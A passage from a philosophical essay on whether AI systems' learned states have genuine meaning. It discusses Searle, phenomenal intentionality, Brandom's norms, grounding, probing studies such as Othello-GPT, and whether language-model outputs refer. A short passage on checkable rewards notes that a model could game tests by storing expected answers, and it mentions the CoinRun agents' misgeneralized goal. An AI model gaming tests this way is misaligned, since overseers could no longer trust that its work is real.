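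Searle's pizza example assumes what he needs to show, which is that meaning is more like digestion than addition. A simulated stomach doesn't digest a pizza, but a program that simulates someone doing addition does produce the sum.

On Searle's view, a learning machine would also need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, and it is hard to see what could show that it had them. We could test for photosynthesis in a plant with unfamiliar chemistry by checking whether it used light to make food, but Searle doesn't accept any behavior as proof of meaning. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to attribute intentionality to a perfectly humanlike robot, but says that we should stop once we learned that a formal program explained its behavior.

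The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. You would probably go on speaking exactly as you do now, but Pylyshyn says that on Searle's view you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. No listener could tell when this happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a related worry about evolution, which can't favor real understanding over a perfect imitation if predators, mates and companions can't tell the two apart. Searle could reply that evolution favored the behavior, and that brains happened to be how animals came to produce it. Even so, until somebody identifies the powers that Searle thinks meaning requires, we have no test for them in a machine.

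### Does meaning come from experience?

Searle's later statements of the argument are as much about consciousness as about understanding. The philosopher Terry Horgan thinks the real lesson of the Chinese room is that original intentionality requires "internal states with intrinsic phenomenal character that is inherently intentional". *Phenomenal character* is what an experience is like for the person who has it, and the view that original content comes from it is called *phenomenal intentionality*. If this view is correct, a system that isn't conscious has no original content, however much it learns.

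Horgan and John Tienson defended the view in 2002, partly by appealing to what it is like to understand something. The sentence "They are hunting dogs" could be about people who are looking for dogs, or about dogs that people use for hunting. The sounds are the same, but hearing it one way seems to be a different experience from hearing it the other way. On their view, this difference in experience is itself a difference in what the hearer is thinking about.

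Supporters of the view also argue from how definite our thoughts are. Their argument uses an example of Quine's, in which a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "attached parts of a rabbit", because wherever there is one there is the other. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. When I think about a rabbit, my thought is definitely about a rabbit and not about attached rabbit parts.
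2. My behavior, my causal links with rabbits and my past fit both contents equally well.
3. What it is like to have the thought fits only one of them.
4. So conscious experience is what makes my thought definite.

If this is right, no amount of training could make the panda pattern as definite as a person's thought. Engineers can add pictures of costumes and raccoons to the training set, but any picture of a panda also shows its parts.

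Dennett would reject the first step because he thinks human thoughts are indefinite in the same way as a machine's states. Someone who finds that hard to believe can still question the third step. Kripke considered whether a special feeling might show that someone means "plus" and not "quus", and compared the feeling to a particular headache that comes whenever one thinks of the plus sign. Nobody could work out from the headache how to add two numbers they had never added before. Horgan would say that the experience of understanding is nothing like a headache, because it is inherently about something. But then it is unclear whether the theory includes an explanation of how a state can be about rabbits, or only the claim that some experiences are.

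The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which someone's conscious experience conflicts with everything else about him. He hears "What's the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers "12", but has the conscious experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience alone determines the content of a thought, he was thinking about 10 and 14 and answered the actual question correctly by luck. It seems at least as natural to say that he was thinking about 5 and 7 and had an odd experience while doing so.

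Unconscious thought creates a further difficulty. A woman in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France. Daniel Tammet, who can recite thousands of digits of pi, reports that he experiences colors that reveal the next digit, but the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that an unconscious calculation probably produces both the digit and the color. If so, the states involved in that calculation seem to be about numbers without being conscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* also mentions that orthodox Christians may have conceived of God and the angels as thinking without feeling.

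Philosophers who tie content to consciousness have several answers:

- Searle requires only that a state could *become* conscious. This covers the sleeping woman's belief, but not the early stages of vision, which nobody can become aware of and which scientists nevertheless describe as representing edges and distances.
- Uriah Kriegel allows unconscious states to have content, but derives it from how an ideal interpreter, who is conscious, would interpret them.
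- Angela Mendelovici is stricter, and denies that such states have any original content at all.

If Kriegel is right that an unconscious state in a person can get its content from the best interpretation of it, then presumably the panda pattern can too. That content would be derived, but no more so than much of the content in a human mind. Mendelovici avoids this result, but only by giving up the idea that unconscious processing is about anything in its own right, an idea that many explanations in psychology seem to assume.

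On this view, a learner would also need the right sort of conscious experience. A robot that felt warm whenever it saw a panda would be conscious, but it might never have the experience of thinking about pandas. Researchers such as Butlin have proposed indicators that could make it more or less probable that a machine is conscious. These indicators could hardly prove consciousness to somebody who thinks a system might have all the same functions without any experience, and it would be even harder to know what the machine was experiencing.

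### Answering for a mistake

Haugeland and the American philosopher Robert Brandom think the missing ingredient is norms, standards that distinguish getting something right from getting it wrong. They think a system means something in its own right only if such standards matter to the system itself. A bathroom scale can be off by two pounds, but the error matters only to the person standing on it.

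In 1981, Haugeland was inclined to credit a robot with opinions of its own if it defended and revised them. In his 2002 discussion of Searle, he asked for more, writing that genuine intelligence presupposes "the capacity for a kind of commitment in how one lives". He had complained long before that computers don't give a damn, and the Stanford Encyclopedia interprets the commitment he describes as love.

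He often used chess to explain what he meant. Suppose a player sees that both of her bishops are on white squares, although she began with one on each color and has not promoted a pawn. The rules make this impossible. She looks again and asks whether somebody bumped the table or she misremembered a move, rather than simply accepting what she sees as new information about bishops. If such things kept happening whatever she did, she would eventually have to admit that this wasn't chess. The sight of the bishops is a problem *for her* because she is committed to the rules. A scientist whose instruments give an impossible reading is in a similar position.

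If somebody labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" and trains a network on it, the network's weights change to make "gibbon" a more likely answer. Nothing in the training process checks whether the label is right. DQN comes a little closer to checking its own errors, because it revises one of its estimates when that estimate differs from another, but it has no way to check whether the reward is right.

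Brandom thinks the standards are social. He compares a child who says "That's red" with a parrot trained to make the same sounds when it sees red things. The parrot may be just as reliable. But the child who calls something red is committed to its being colored and not green, and other people can ask her why she thinks so. If she has no good answer, she ought to take it back. Brandom describes speakers as keeping score of what they and others are committed to and what they are entitled to say. In his view, original intentionality belongs to communities that do this, and simpler systems have content only because members of such a community interpret them.

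This makes correction look important, and training involves a lot of it. In a 1982 essay on Heidegger, Haugeland himself tried to explain how norms could arise among creatures that imitate one another and discourage anyone who behaves differently. Perhaps a training signal could create norms in the same way.

Correcting a network changes what it does without making it responsible for what it did. A shock also changes how *Aplysia* responds to touch, and nobody thinks the slug has accepted that it was wrong. But a small child is not very different at first. When her parents correct her for calling an airplane a bird, she may simply stop doing it. Later she asks why, disputes some of the corrections, and corrects her parents. So being corrected could be how a learner enters the practice of giving and questioning corrections, but it isn't enough to make the learner a participant.

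The normative accounts therefore require a machine to be able to treat standards as binding on itself and, on Brandom's version, on others. They also give us a clearer idea of what to look for than the other two views do. We could put a few wrong labels in the training data and see whether the system rejects them, gives relevant reasons, and withdraws an objection when someone shows that the label was right. We could also see whether it stands by its earlier statements when they become inconvenient. Haugeland might still wonder whether such a system cared about being right or only behaved as if it did. Brandom has less reason for this doubt, because he explains commitments by how participants treat one another.

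*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes a similar view but starts from Wittgenstein. It argues that humans and artificial systems differ in kind, because understanding depends on taking part in shared practices and accountability, against a common background. It recalls Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a lion if it could talk. This argument gives us reason to doubt that fluent output is enough for understanding. But unless the common background has to be human, it doesn't give us reason to think that no machine could ever take part in a practice.

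The social account also faces an objection that has nothing to do with machines. The bird that learned to eat red pellets doesn't hold anyone to account, so on Brandom's view its states have only the content that we give them. Anyone who thinks that birds perceive food in their own right will want to say that norms explain only a more demanding kind of meaning.

### Sampling and choosing

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) uses the distinction between original and derived intentionality to argue that large language models are not morally responsible for their outputs. Keshet calls the original kind "intrinsic". He argues that only an agent that can commit itself to things can be responsible, and that such an agent needs both intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard its actions as its own. In his view, language models lack both, so responsibility stays with the people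 who design, deploy and use them.

The title refers to how these models produce text. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a procedure then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet points out that this randomness isn't choice, since an action is free because it is the agent's own, not because it is unpredictable. That is surely right, but it only removes one bad argument that models choose.

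Keshet's case against intrinsic intentionality relies on the example of a thermometer that reads 22°C. If the reading is wrong, he says, the thermometer has malfunctioned but is not mistaken, because the reading means nothing to it. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't *is* mistaken. He places language models with the thermometer because, he argues, training gives them statistical regularities in the use of words but no grasp of what the words mean.

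Keshet defines intrinsic intentionality both as aboutness that doesn't depend on outside interpretation and as aboutness that has meaning for the subject. If Dretske is right, learned content fits the first definition without fitting the second. R was about pellets before anybody interpreted it, but the bird need not have grasped what R meant. Keshet's division doesn't cover such a state, so showing that a model doesn't grasp its own states would not show that their content comes from its users. It might still show that the model isn't responsible for anything, which is his main conclusion.

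Keshet also describes training only as learning to predict the next piece of text from the correct earlier text, and says that sampling plays no part in it. This leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own outputs. Including it wouldn't refute him, since a reward doesn't make anyone take responsibility, but by omitting it he fails to consider the kind of learning that Butlin thinks can produce agency.

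Keshet observes that a model may say that people ought to keep promises and later defend breaking them, without any capacity to reconcile the two. That suggests a way to test whether a model has what he requires, though people fail this test too, and he doesn't say that passing it would be enough. He considers the objection that a system might have the right functional organization, and replies that this wouldn't by itself make its states meaningful for it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) gives evidence a larger role. It acknowledges that a language model may answer inconsistently, but notes that many systems would benefit from internal states that play the role of beliefs, and suggests that whether they have such states is "largely an empirical matter".

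### Doing without the distinction

Choi rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He starts with what the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room would have to contain. People can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, and no finite book can list every answer, so the rulebook must contain a method for multiplying. That method will give correct answers to questions the rulebook's author never considered.

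Choi turns this into a measure, which he calls intelligence density:

I = log N / C

Here N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce, meaning outputs that nobody could predict from one another, and C is the length of the system's full description. A table of the 100 products of single digits, at about 7 bits each, has a C of 700. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of 100, about 6.6, by 700 gives a density of about 0.01. A table for two-digit numbers needs around 10,000 entries, so its density is below 0.0002. A multiplication program stays the same size however long the numbers get, so its density keeps rising. Choi says that a system *knows* a domain, such as arithmetic, if its outputs can increase without limit while its description stays fixed.

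Choi then identifies intentionality with the existence of such a finite mechanism, whether in silicon or in a brain. A machine would need nothing besides the mechanism, and we could look for it by giving the machine problems too long to have memorized. He explicitly leaves aside whether a programmer, training or evolution produced the mechanism, so the chance network would have as much intentionality as the trained one.

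Choi's framework is testable, but it attributes intentionality generously. A short program for multiplying would have intentionality in the same sense as a mathematician. Choi accepts that he is offering a competing framework and has not refuted Searle on Searle's own terms. He also sets aside consciousness and reserves "understanding" for the ability to construct and change such mechanisms.

The bigger problem is that Choi needs someone or something to specify the domain. He says that meaning depends on the mechanism and the domain together, so the same output can be right in one domain and wrong in another. A machine that prints "1 + 1 = 0" is wrong in ordinary arithmetic but right in arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 equals 0. We can't tell from the mechanism alone which kind of arithmetic the machine is doing. If its users decide, the meaning of its output is derived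 after all. If training settled it, by rewarding 0 as the answer to 1 + 1, then the machine's history helps determine what its output means, and Choi's framework leaves that history out.

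## What does training give a large language model?

If a system's history helps to determine what its states are about, then what a large language model's states are about depends partly on its training. Most of the models people now use have been trained to predict text, to produce responses people prefer, and to complete tasks whose results a program can check. Success means something different in each case, so each kind of training could give a model's internal states different functions.

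### Predicting text

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a *vector*, a list of numbers, and its layers adjust these vectors based on the surrounding text. It then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, *pre-training*, engineers give the model part of a passage, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and change its weights to make that token more probable. The passage itself contains the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data.

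In training, the "correct" next token is only the one that somebody wrote. Suppose that in the training text, "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 60% of the time and with "Sydney" 40% of the time (the numbers are invented). The usual measure of error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gives Canberra 0.6 and Sydney 0.4 has an average error of about 0.67. A model that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an average error of about 1.85, although Canberra is the capital. Training would push the second model toward giving Sydney a probability of 0.4, the rate at which people made the mistake in the text.

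The main difficulty with the idea that pre-training gives a model states that are about the world is that prediction may reward the model for tracking words without rewarding it for tracking what they describe. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that goes on answering "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks we should decide between these descriptions of the task by looking at the model's training, and that pre-training alone supports only the second. In pre-training, a false but probable sentence would never have counted against the model.

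In 2022 Butlin argued that models trained only on prediction are not agents, because nothing they produce in training affects what they see next. He notes that this is easy to miss when people use the models to write. To write a paragraph, a model adds each token to its input and runs again, so it could be useful to choose a word for what it makes possible later, but pre-training does not teach the model to do that. Some translation programs compare several complete sentences before choosing one. Butlin says this isn't agency either, because they don't choose a sentence for its effect on future inputs.

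### Learning what people prefer

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a pre-trained model produces several responses to a prompt and people rank them, usually with instructions to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. A second network learns to predict the rankings. Its predictions then serve as rewards, and reinforcement learning changes the first model so that its responses receive higher rewards.

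Suppose the raters give 1 to "Canberra" and 0 to "Sydney". A model that says "Canberra" 60 percent of the time earns 0.6 on average, and a model that always says "Canberra" earns 1. Training now favors the true answer over the typical mixture of answers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that human feedback gives a language model a new kind of function, the *ultimate* function of producing true statements. Its *proximate* function is predicting the next token, which it can do well or badly whatever the world is like. Once it also has the ultimate function, a false statement is a failure by the model's own standard. The model need not be accurate to have this function. Prey animals often flee from a harmless rustle, because a false alarm does them much less harm than a missed predator, but their alarm state can still represent predators.

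Raters reward what they believe to be true, so if most of them thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the model would learn to say so. But the facts help to explain the rewards as long as the raters' beliefs depend on the facts. Similarly, a parent who teaches a child about birds relies on her own beliefs, and the child still learns about birds. On subjects where raters are ignorant or easily impressed, the training may only give the model the function of sounding right to them.

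### Rewards that a program can check

Engineers can train models on some tasks without human raters. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly after pre-training. The rewards came from simple rules, which mainly checked whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct or whether code passed its tests. The model's success rate on a single attempt at a set of competition problems rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. Its responses also grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of how to reason.

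A small problem such as 17 × 24 shows why. The model gets no reward for writing "17 × 20 = 340" in itself. But those tokens become part of its next input and make it easier to write "17 × 4 = 68" and then "408", which is rewarded. The model becomes more likely to write the first step because of what it leads to, much as DQN learned to pick up the key because it led to the treasure.

This seems to meet Butlin's requirement that learning be sensitive to how outputs help later on, provided each token counts as a separate output. Counting tokens separately seems more accurate than treating the whole response as one output, because training changes the probability of each token and each token alters the next input. If the whole response were a single output, training would resemble a bandit problem, in which an output doesn't affect the next input, as with pulling a slot machine's lever. Butlin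 doesn't consider learning of that kind enough for agency. The same argument applies to learning from human feedback, where people also judge whole responses.

The doubt is harder to maintain when a model uses tools. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had used reinforcement learning to teach both models how and when to use tools. Suppose a model has to repair a program and is rewarded only if the repair works. Running the program's tests earns no reward, but it produces an error message that shows which line to change. The model did not write that message, so its output has affected its next input in the way that pre-training left out.

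Butlin had already thought that a chatbot could act instrumentally if it predicted how a user would respond to each possible reply, evaluated the resulting conversations, and chose a reply accordingly. His conclusion about pre-trained models still holds for models that have only been pre-trained, but not for those that have also had this kind of training. By his criterion, the latter are agents, at least when they do the sort of thing this training shaped.

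Checkable rewards don't settle what a model has learned to pursue. If engineers test a sorting program on four lists, a program that stores the four expected answers will pass. Training can favor a model that writes real sorting programs over one that games the tests only if some test distinguishes them. The CoinRun agents' training had the same limitation, since it couldn't distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Checks in mathematics also reward a model for keeping track of numbers, but not for keeping track of facts such as who governs Poland.

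### From words to the world

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, since each word would lead only to more words. He used the term *symbol grounding problem* for the task of explaining how symbols get connected to anything besides other symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models face a version of the same problem, even though these models calculate with vectors rather than the fixed symbols of older programs.

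Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model can't learn meaning from text alone, and they illustrated this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. It may send a sensible reply to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut, and Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't understand the word.

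"Grounding" can mean several things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing it is about.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it to perceptions or movements.
- **Relational grounding** connects it to other words or concepts.
- **Communicative grounding** depends on what speakers share when they talk to each other.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects it to a body of stored knowledge.

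They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the other four kinds only connect representations to other representations. If "coconut" gets its meaning from its links with "palm" and "milk", we still need to explain why those words are about anything. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved.

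In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state refers only if it carries information about something in the world and selection or learning preserved it because carrying that information was useful. The published version of the paper appeared in 2026, and they summarized it in a blog post with the same title.

One argument that a language model's states can be about the world is that people who live in the world wrote its training text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, who often learned about it the same way, but our thoughts are still about uranium. A language model could be one more link in this chain. Its states would then be about uranium without anyone having to interpret them, even though the model needed other people to acquire them.

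A person who reads about uranium understands the description by drawing on experience of seeing metal, feeling heavy things and being ill, whereas a language model learns everything secondhand. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to a related worry with the *sensorigraph*, an imaginary implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. Engineers could train a network on millions of these recordings to predict what comes next. The network would have far richer material than text, but still only records of other people's encounters with the world. So if learning secondhand rules out reference, adding sights and sounds would not be enough to restore it.

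Williams raises a different difficulty. Words often occur without the things they stand for, as when people talk about coconuts that are absent, eaten or imaginary. Dretske's strict definition of indication does not work here, because it requires a signal to guarantee what it indicates. The argument needs a looser notion of information, but this raises the question of which of the many things correlated with a word the model's state is about.

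Coelho Mollo and Millière answer this question by appealing to selection. Fine-tuning for accuracy preserves internal states that help the model give true answers through the information they carry. One reader of their post objected that engineers also tune industrial controllers until they work. They do, but an engineer who tunes an oven controller generally knows which of its states stands for the temperature, whereas nobody chose a state of the language model to stand for uranium.

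*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) puts more weight on the relations among words. It suggests that if models refer at all, they do so because people's use of words to refer has left traces in language, which training turns into stable numerical relations. As with McCarthy's cryptogram, the relations in an enormous body of text would fit few things other than our world. But even if only one interpretation fits, it may need an interpreter, so the appeal to selection is still needed.

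### A map that nobody reads

Researchers have found many structures inside language models that match structures outside them. According to Williams, words for similar colors produce similar patterns of activity, even in models that have only received text. Other researchers estimated where a landmark is, or when an event took place, from a model's activity as it processed the name.

Researchers usually look for information inside a network with a *probe*, a much simpler program that learns to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. If a probe can predict a city's latitude, the activity carries information about latitude, but the network may not use it. A probe might find a pattern in the shades of someone's neurons that matched the layout of her town, but nothing in her brain responds to the color of its neurons.

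Many similarities between large networks can also arise by chance. Landau and Keren discuss the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", the claim that large models are becoming more alike internally because they are converging on the structure of a single reality. They report later work by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that accidental matches become more common as models grow. Correcting for this removed many of the reported similarities, although more local ones remained.

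Williams therefore sets two conditions for a match to give a model's states real-world content:

1. **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing in the model must respond to the internal structure.
2. **Success relevance.** How well that structure matches the world must help to explain how well the model performs its task.

Williams finds some evidence for causal sensitivity in an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about Poland's capital, it seemed to add a particular vector to its internal activity. The researchers then added that vector while the model was processing other countries, which pushed the answer toward "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. However, he reports that the intervention had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

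The second condition is harder to test because the world and text about it are so similar in structure. An internal map might help a model because it matches how countries relate to their capitals, or because it matches how people use those words together. Williams suggests looking for cases where the two differ, as they may with Australia if people mention it more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra. Researchers could adjust the model's activity to match the facts more closely, then adjust it to match the pattern of words, and compare how much each change helps.

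Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They moved a model's activity for a city such as Tokyo away from what a probe associated with the city's true coordinates, and the model became worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that they didn't try the corresponding change for patterns of words. Chen's team also counted true answers as successes, although both of their models had learned only by prediction. On Williams's account, such models succeed when their answers are probable.

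A model whose only task is prediction could still have states about real capitals. Suppose it must continue a story told by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the actual capital and then adjust its answer toward a likely mistake. The state for the actual capital would be useful because it was correct, even though the output was false.

### A model that learned Othello

The best-known experiment on this question used Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white disks on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's disks between two of the player's own, and the trapped disks then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colors of disks all over the board.

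In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, now known as Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million artificially generated Othello games. Each move was a token for a square. The model never received a picture of the board or the rules, and its only task was to predict the next move. It learned to choose a legal move about 99.99 percent of the time. The researchers also trained a model on data that left out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. It played those games almost as well, so it had not simply memorized lists.

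The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best simple probe, which could only add up weighted activity, was right about 80 percent of the time, and a slightly more complicated one was right about 98 percent of the time. Because a probe can make some correct predictions without using anything the model learned, the researchers also tried probes on a network with random weights. Those were right about 74 percent of the time, and the improvement over that figure must come from what the model learned.

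In the most important test, the researchers changed the model's activity until the probe's output changed to a different color for one disk, and then checked which moves the model predicted. Its predictions mostly fit the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per board, compared with about 2.7 without the intervention. These errors included both illegal moves that it predicted and legal moves that it missed. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. So the activity helped to control the model's predictions, as well as correlating with the board.

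Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively claim that prediction alone can sometimes select for states about whatever produces the data. Othello-GPT is the clearest support for this claim, but it is a favorable case because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves can come next. Text about Poland depends on the writers' beliefs, interests and readers as well as on Poland, so a model can predict it partly by tracking the writers.

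In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that simple probes of a model trained on Othello games worked very well if they classified disks as "mine" or "theirs" instead of "black" or "white". The model's states seem to represent whether a disk belongs to the player about to move. This is a mild example of content that doesn't line up with human concepts, a possibility that Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously.

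In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and colleagues (2025) later tested whether models rely on such structures when they learn something new. They gave trained models small amounts of data from a new task and examined how the models generalized. Different Othello boards can allow the same next moves, and the models tended to treat such boards alike. A model trained to reconstruct the board sometimes misplaced disks but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. A model trained on the paths of planets predicted their positions well but didn't recover Newton's law of gravitation when it had to learn the forces between them.

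This is consistent with the earlier intervention, which showed that activity associated with individual disks affected the predicted moves. It suggests that the model often carries over less than a full representation of the board to new tasks. We should expect this if training gives states their functions, because training on prediction rewarded the model for distinguishing boards only when the difference affected which moves came next.

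### Do the model's words mean anything?

A model could have states with content and still produce meaningless sentences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only if they are produced with the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

In one thought experiment, Sita sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her statement is taken to be false, even though all her listeners could interpret it as true. So her intention must help determine what "bat" meant, and without any intention, nothing would make one meaning correct rather than the other.

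Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the same is true of all words. "There is something in the boot" could be about footwear or a car, depending on whether the speaker is using Canadian or British English, and any string of letters could belong to indefinitely many possible languages. Speakers don't have to think consciously about any of this. They think it is enough that a speaker has an internal representation of what she means and that this representation explains why she says what she does.

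They give several reasons for denying that language models meet this condition. Tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as language. "Bat" gets the same vector whichever meaning it has. And they say that training, from start to finish, teaches models only to predict tokens.

These reasons seem weak. Nerve cells also send the same kind of signal whether they are processing speech or a smell, and we don't conclude that nobody means anything. "Bat" starts with the same vector every time, but later layers change it to fit the context, so a sentence about caves and one about baseball can produce different internal states. Describing all training as prediction leaves out reinforcement learning, which rewards a response for being true or for working.

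In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that a language model's words can refer because the model got them from people who used them to refer. They compare a model that uses the name "Peano" to Lucy, who has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Her only belief about him is false, since Gödel proved it. But when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him.

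Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example of Kripke's. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. To refer to the emperor, he must not only get the name from other people but also intend to use it as they do. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, but think it could be as slight as an unconscious intention to belong to a community of speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that such a slight intention might determine which language someone is speaking but not what they mean on a particular occasion.

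Mandelkern and Linzen's account works better for "Peano" than for "bat", because the community uses "bat" for both an animal and a piece of sports equipment. If a user asks what is squeaking in the attic and the model answers "a bat", something has to connect that use of the word with the animal. The model's internal state could do this if training has made the state about the animal and the state causes the model to produce the word. Such a state would come close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye mean by an implicit intention. The dispute about words then depends largely on whether the model's states have content.

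Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider a view on which a language model needs no intentions for its words to have meaning. On this view, the model is like a library or a photocopier. A photocopy is meaningful because the original page is, and even the new sentences a model produces get their meaning from the human text it learned from. This makes the content of the model's words derived in the ordinary sense, with human authors as its source.

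New names are difficult for this view to explain. Suppose a model working on a company's software notices a fault that stops the backups every Tuesday, names it "the Juniper bug", and uses that name for the rest of the session. Nobody had noticed the fault before, so there was no human use of "Juniper" for it that the model could copy. Lederman and Mahowald call this the *novel reference problem*. One solution they discuss is that the model, like a librarian, has beliefs and intentions of its own.

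The name "the Juniper bug" would still refer to the same fault if the model later discovered that the fault stops the backups on Wednesdays too and corrected its description without changing the name. The name is therefore not merely short for "the fault that stops the backups on Tuesdays", so a defender of the library view cannot account for it just by saying that each of those words has a human source.

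Ordinary programs also invent names. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a computer, may create the label "L42" for a place in memory, and nobody thinks the compiler has intentions. But a programmer wrote the rule that determines what "L42" stands for. Nobody wrote such a rule for "Juniper", so what the name stands for must depend on how the model uses it during the session.

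### Does a conversation count as experience?

Engineers usually stop changing a model's weights before people use it, but models still adapt during a conversation. Suppose a user repeatedly asks a model to choose A or B and tells it how many points it has won each time. A always gives 2 points and B always gives 7. After a few rounds, the model will probably choose B every time, although its weights have not changed.

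A language model can also learn a task from examples in its input, which researchers call *in-context learning*. In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that this is genuine learning, though it doesn't last beyond the conversation. They cited work suggesting that processing the examples is equivalent to temporarily changing the model's weights. They also mentioned an experiment in which a model saw a few color names with the numbers computers use for those colors, and could then give roughly the right numbers for other names. Since the right numbers depend on the colors, they thought such a task could set a standard of success that involves the world.

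The comparison with weight changes is suggestive, but some of the main results are about simplified networks. The color examples also differ from the game with A and B because they show the model what to do but give no feedback on anything it has done.

The game looks more like experience, because the model's choices affected what the user told it, which in turn affected its next choices. By contrast, the counter in Dennett's coin detector recorded past coins without affecting which ones the device accepted. One could still say that the model hasn't learned, because pre-training and later training had already disposed it to prefer B whenever its input shows that B gives more points. On this view, the conversation only gives the model a new input, as a cold day does to a thermostat.

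A forged conversation makes this objection stronger. A user could write twenty rounds of the game, paste them in, and get the same choice of B from a model that had never played. If learning requires that the rewards really occurred, then whether the model has learned depends on something that doesn't affect how it works now. Philosophers who hold that Swampman's states lack content because he has no history should not find this too surprising, but it would be odd if the model's state had content only after the real game.

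Millikan's account of the chameleon describes both cases better. The chameleon's skin has the function of matching its surroundings, and training similarly gives a model the function of adjusting to information in its input. A state that comes to favor B can then represent B as the better choice without any lasting change in the weights. After the forged game, the state represents the same thing, and it may be wrong. On this account, the state's content depends on both earlier training and the conversation, and we don't need to decide whether in-context learning is learning in the strictest sense.

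Many systems also keep notes between conversations. Suppose a model writes "the supplier's website takes ten seconds to load" in a file, and a program adds this note to the model's input whenever the model later visits the site. The note changes the larger system, which includes the file, but not the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the model, the whole arrangement at one moment, or the process of using tools over time. They suggest that different parts of such a system might get content from different histories.

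A file that keeps every note is only a record. If the system keeps the notes that led to successful purchases and deletes those that didn't, the surviving notes are there because of what they did, much as training preserves some weights and changes others. The larger system would then have learned by Dretske's standard as well as in the everyday sense. The English words in the note would still get their ordinary meaning from people, but the note's function of making the system wait for this website would come from the system's own history. If the site became faster, the system would keep waiting ten seconds until something led it to revise the note, even though the model's weights had not changed since the engineers finished training it.

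## When does learned content justify talk of beliefs and desires?

The purchasing system has a note that the supplier's website is slow, and it waits because of the note. It is natural to say that the system believes the site is slow, but we would hesitate to say so if the note had no other effect. For example, a user in a hurry might ask which of two suppliers can confirm an order within five seconds, and the system might recommend the slow one. The word "belief" would fit much better if the system recommended the other supplier, attributed a late order to the slow website, and dropped the note once the site got faster.

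A state's content does not settle whether the state is a belief, because people can take different attitudes to the same content. One person believes that the shop has shut, another fears that it has, and a novelist imagines it. Roughly, to believe something is to treat it as true, including when deciding what to do. To desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. A language model could have a state about a museum closing at five both when it advises a tourist and when it makes up a story, but it would be treating the closing time as true only when advising the tourist.

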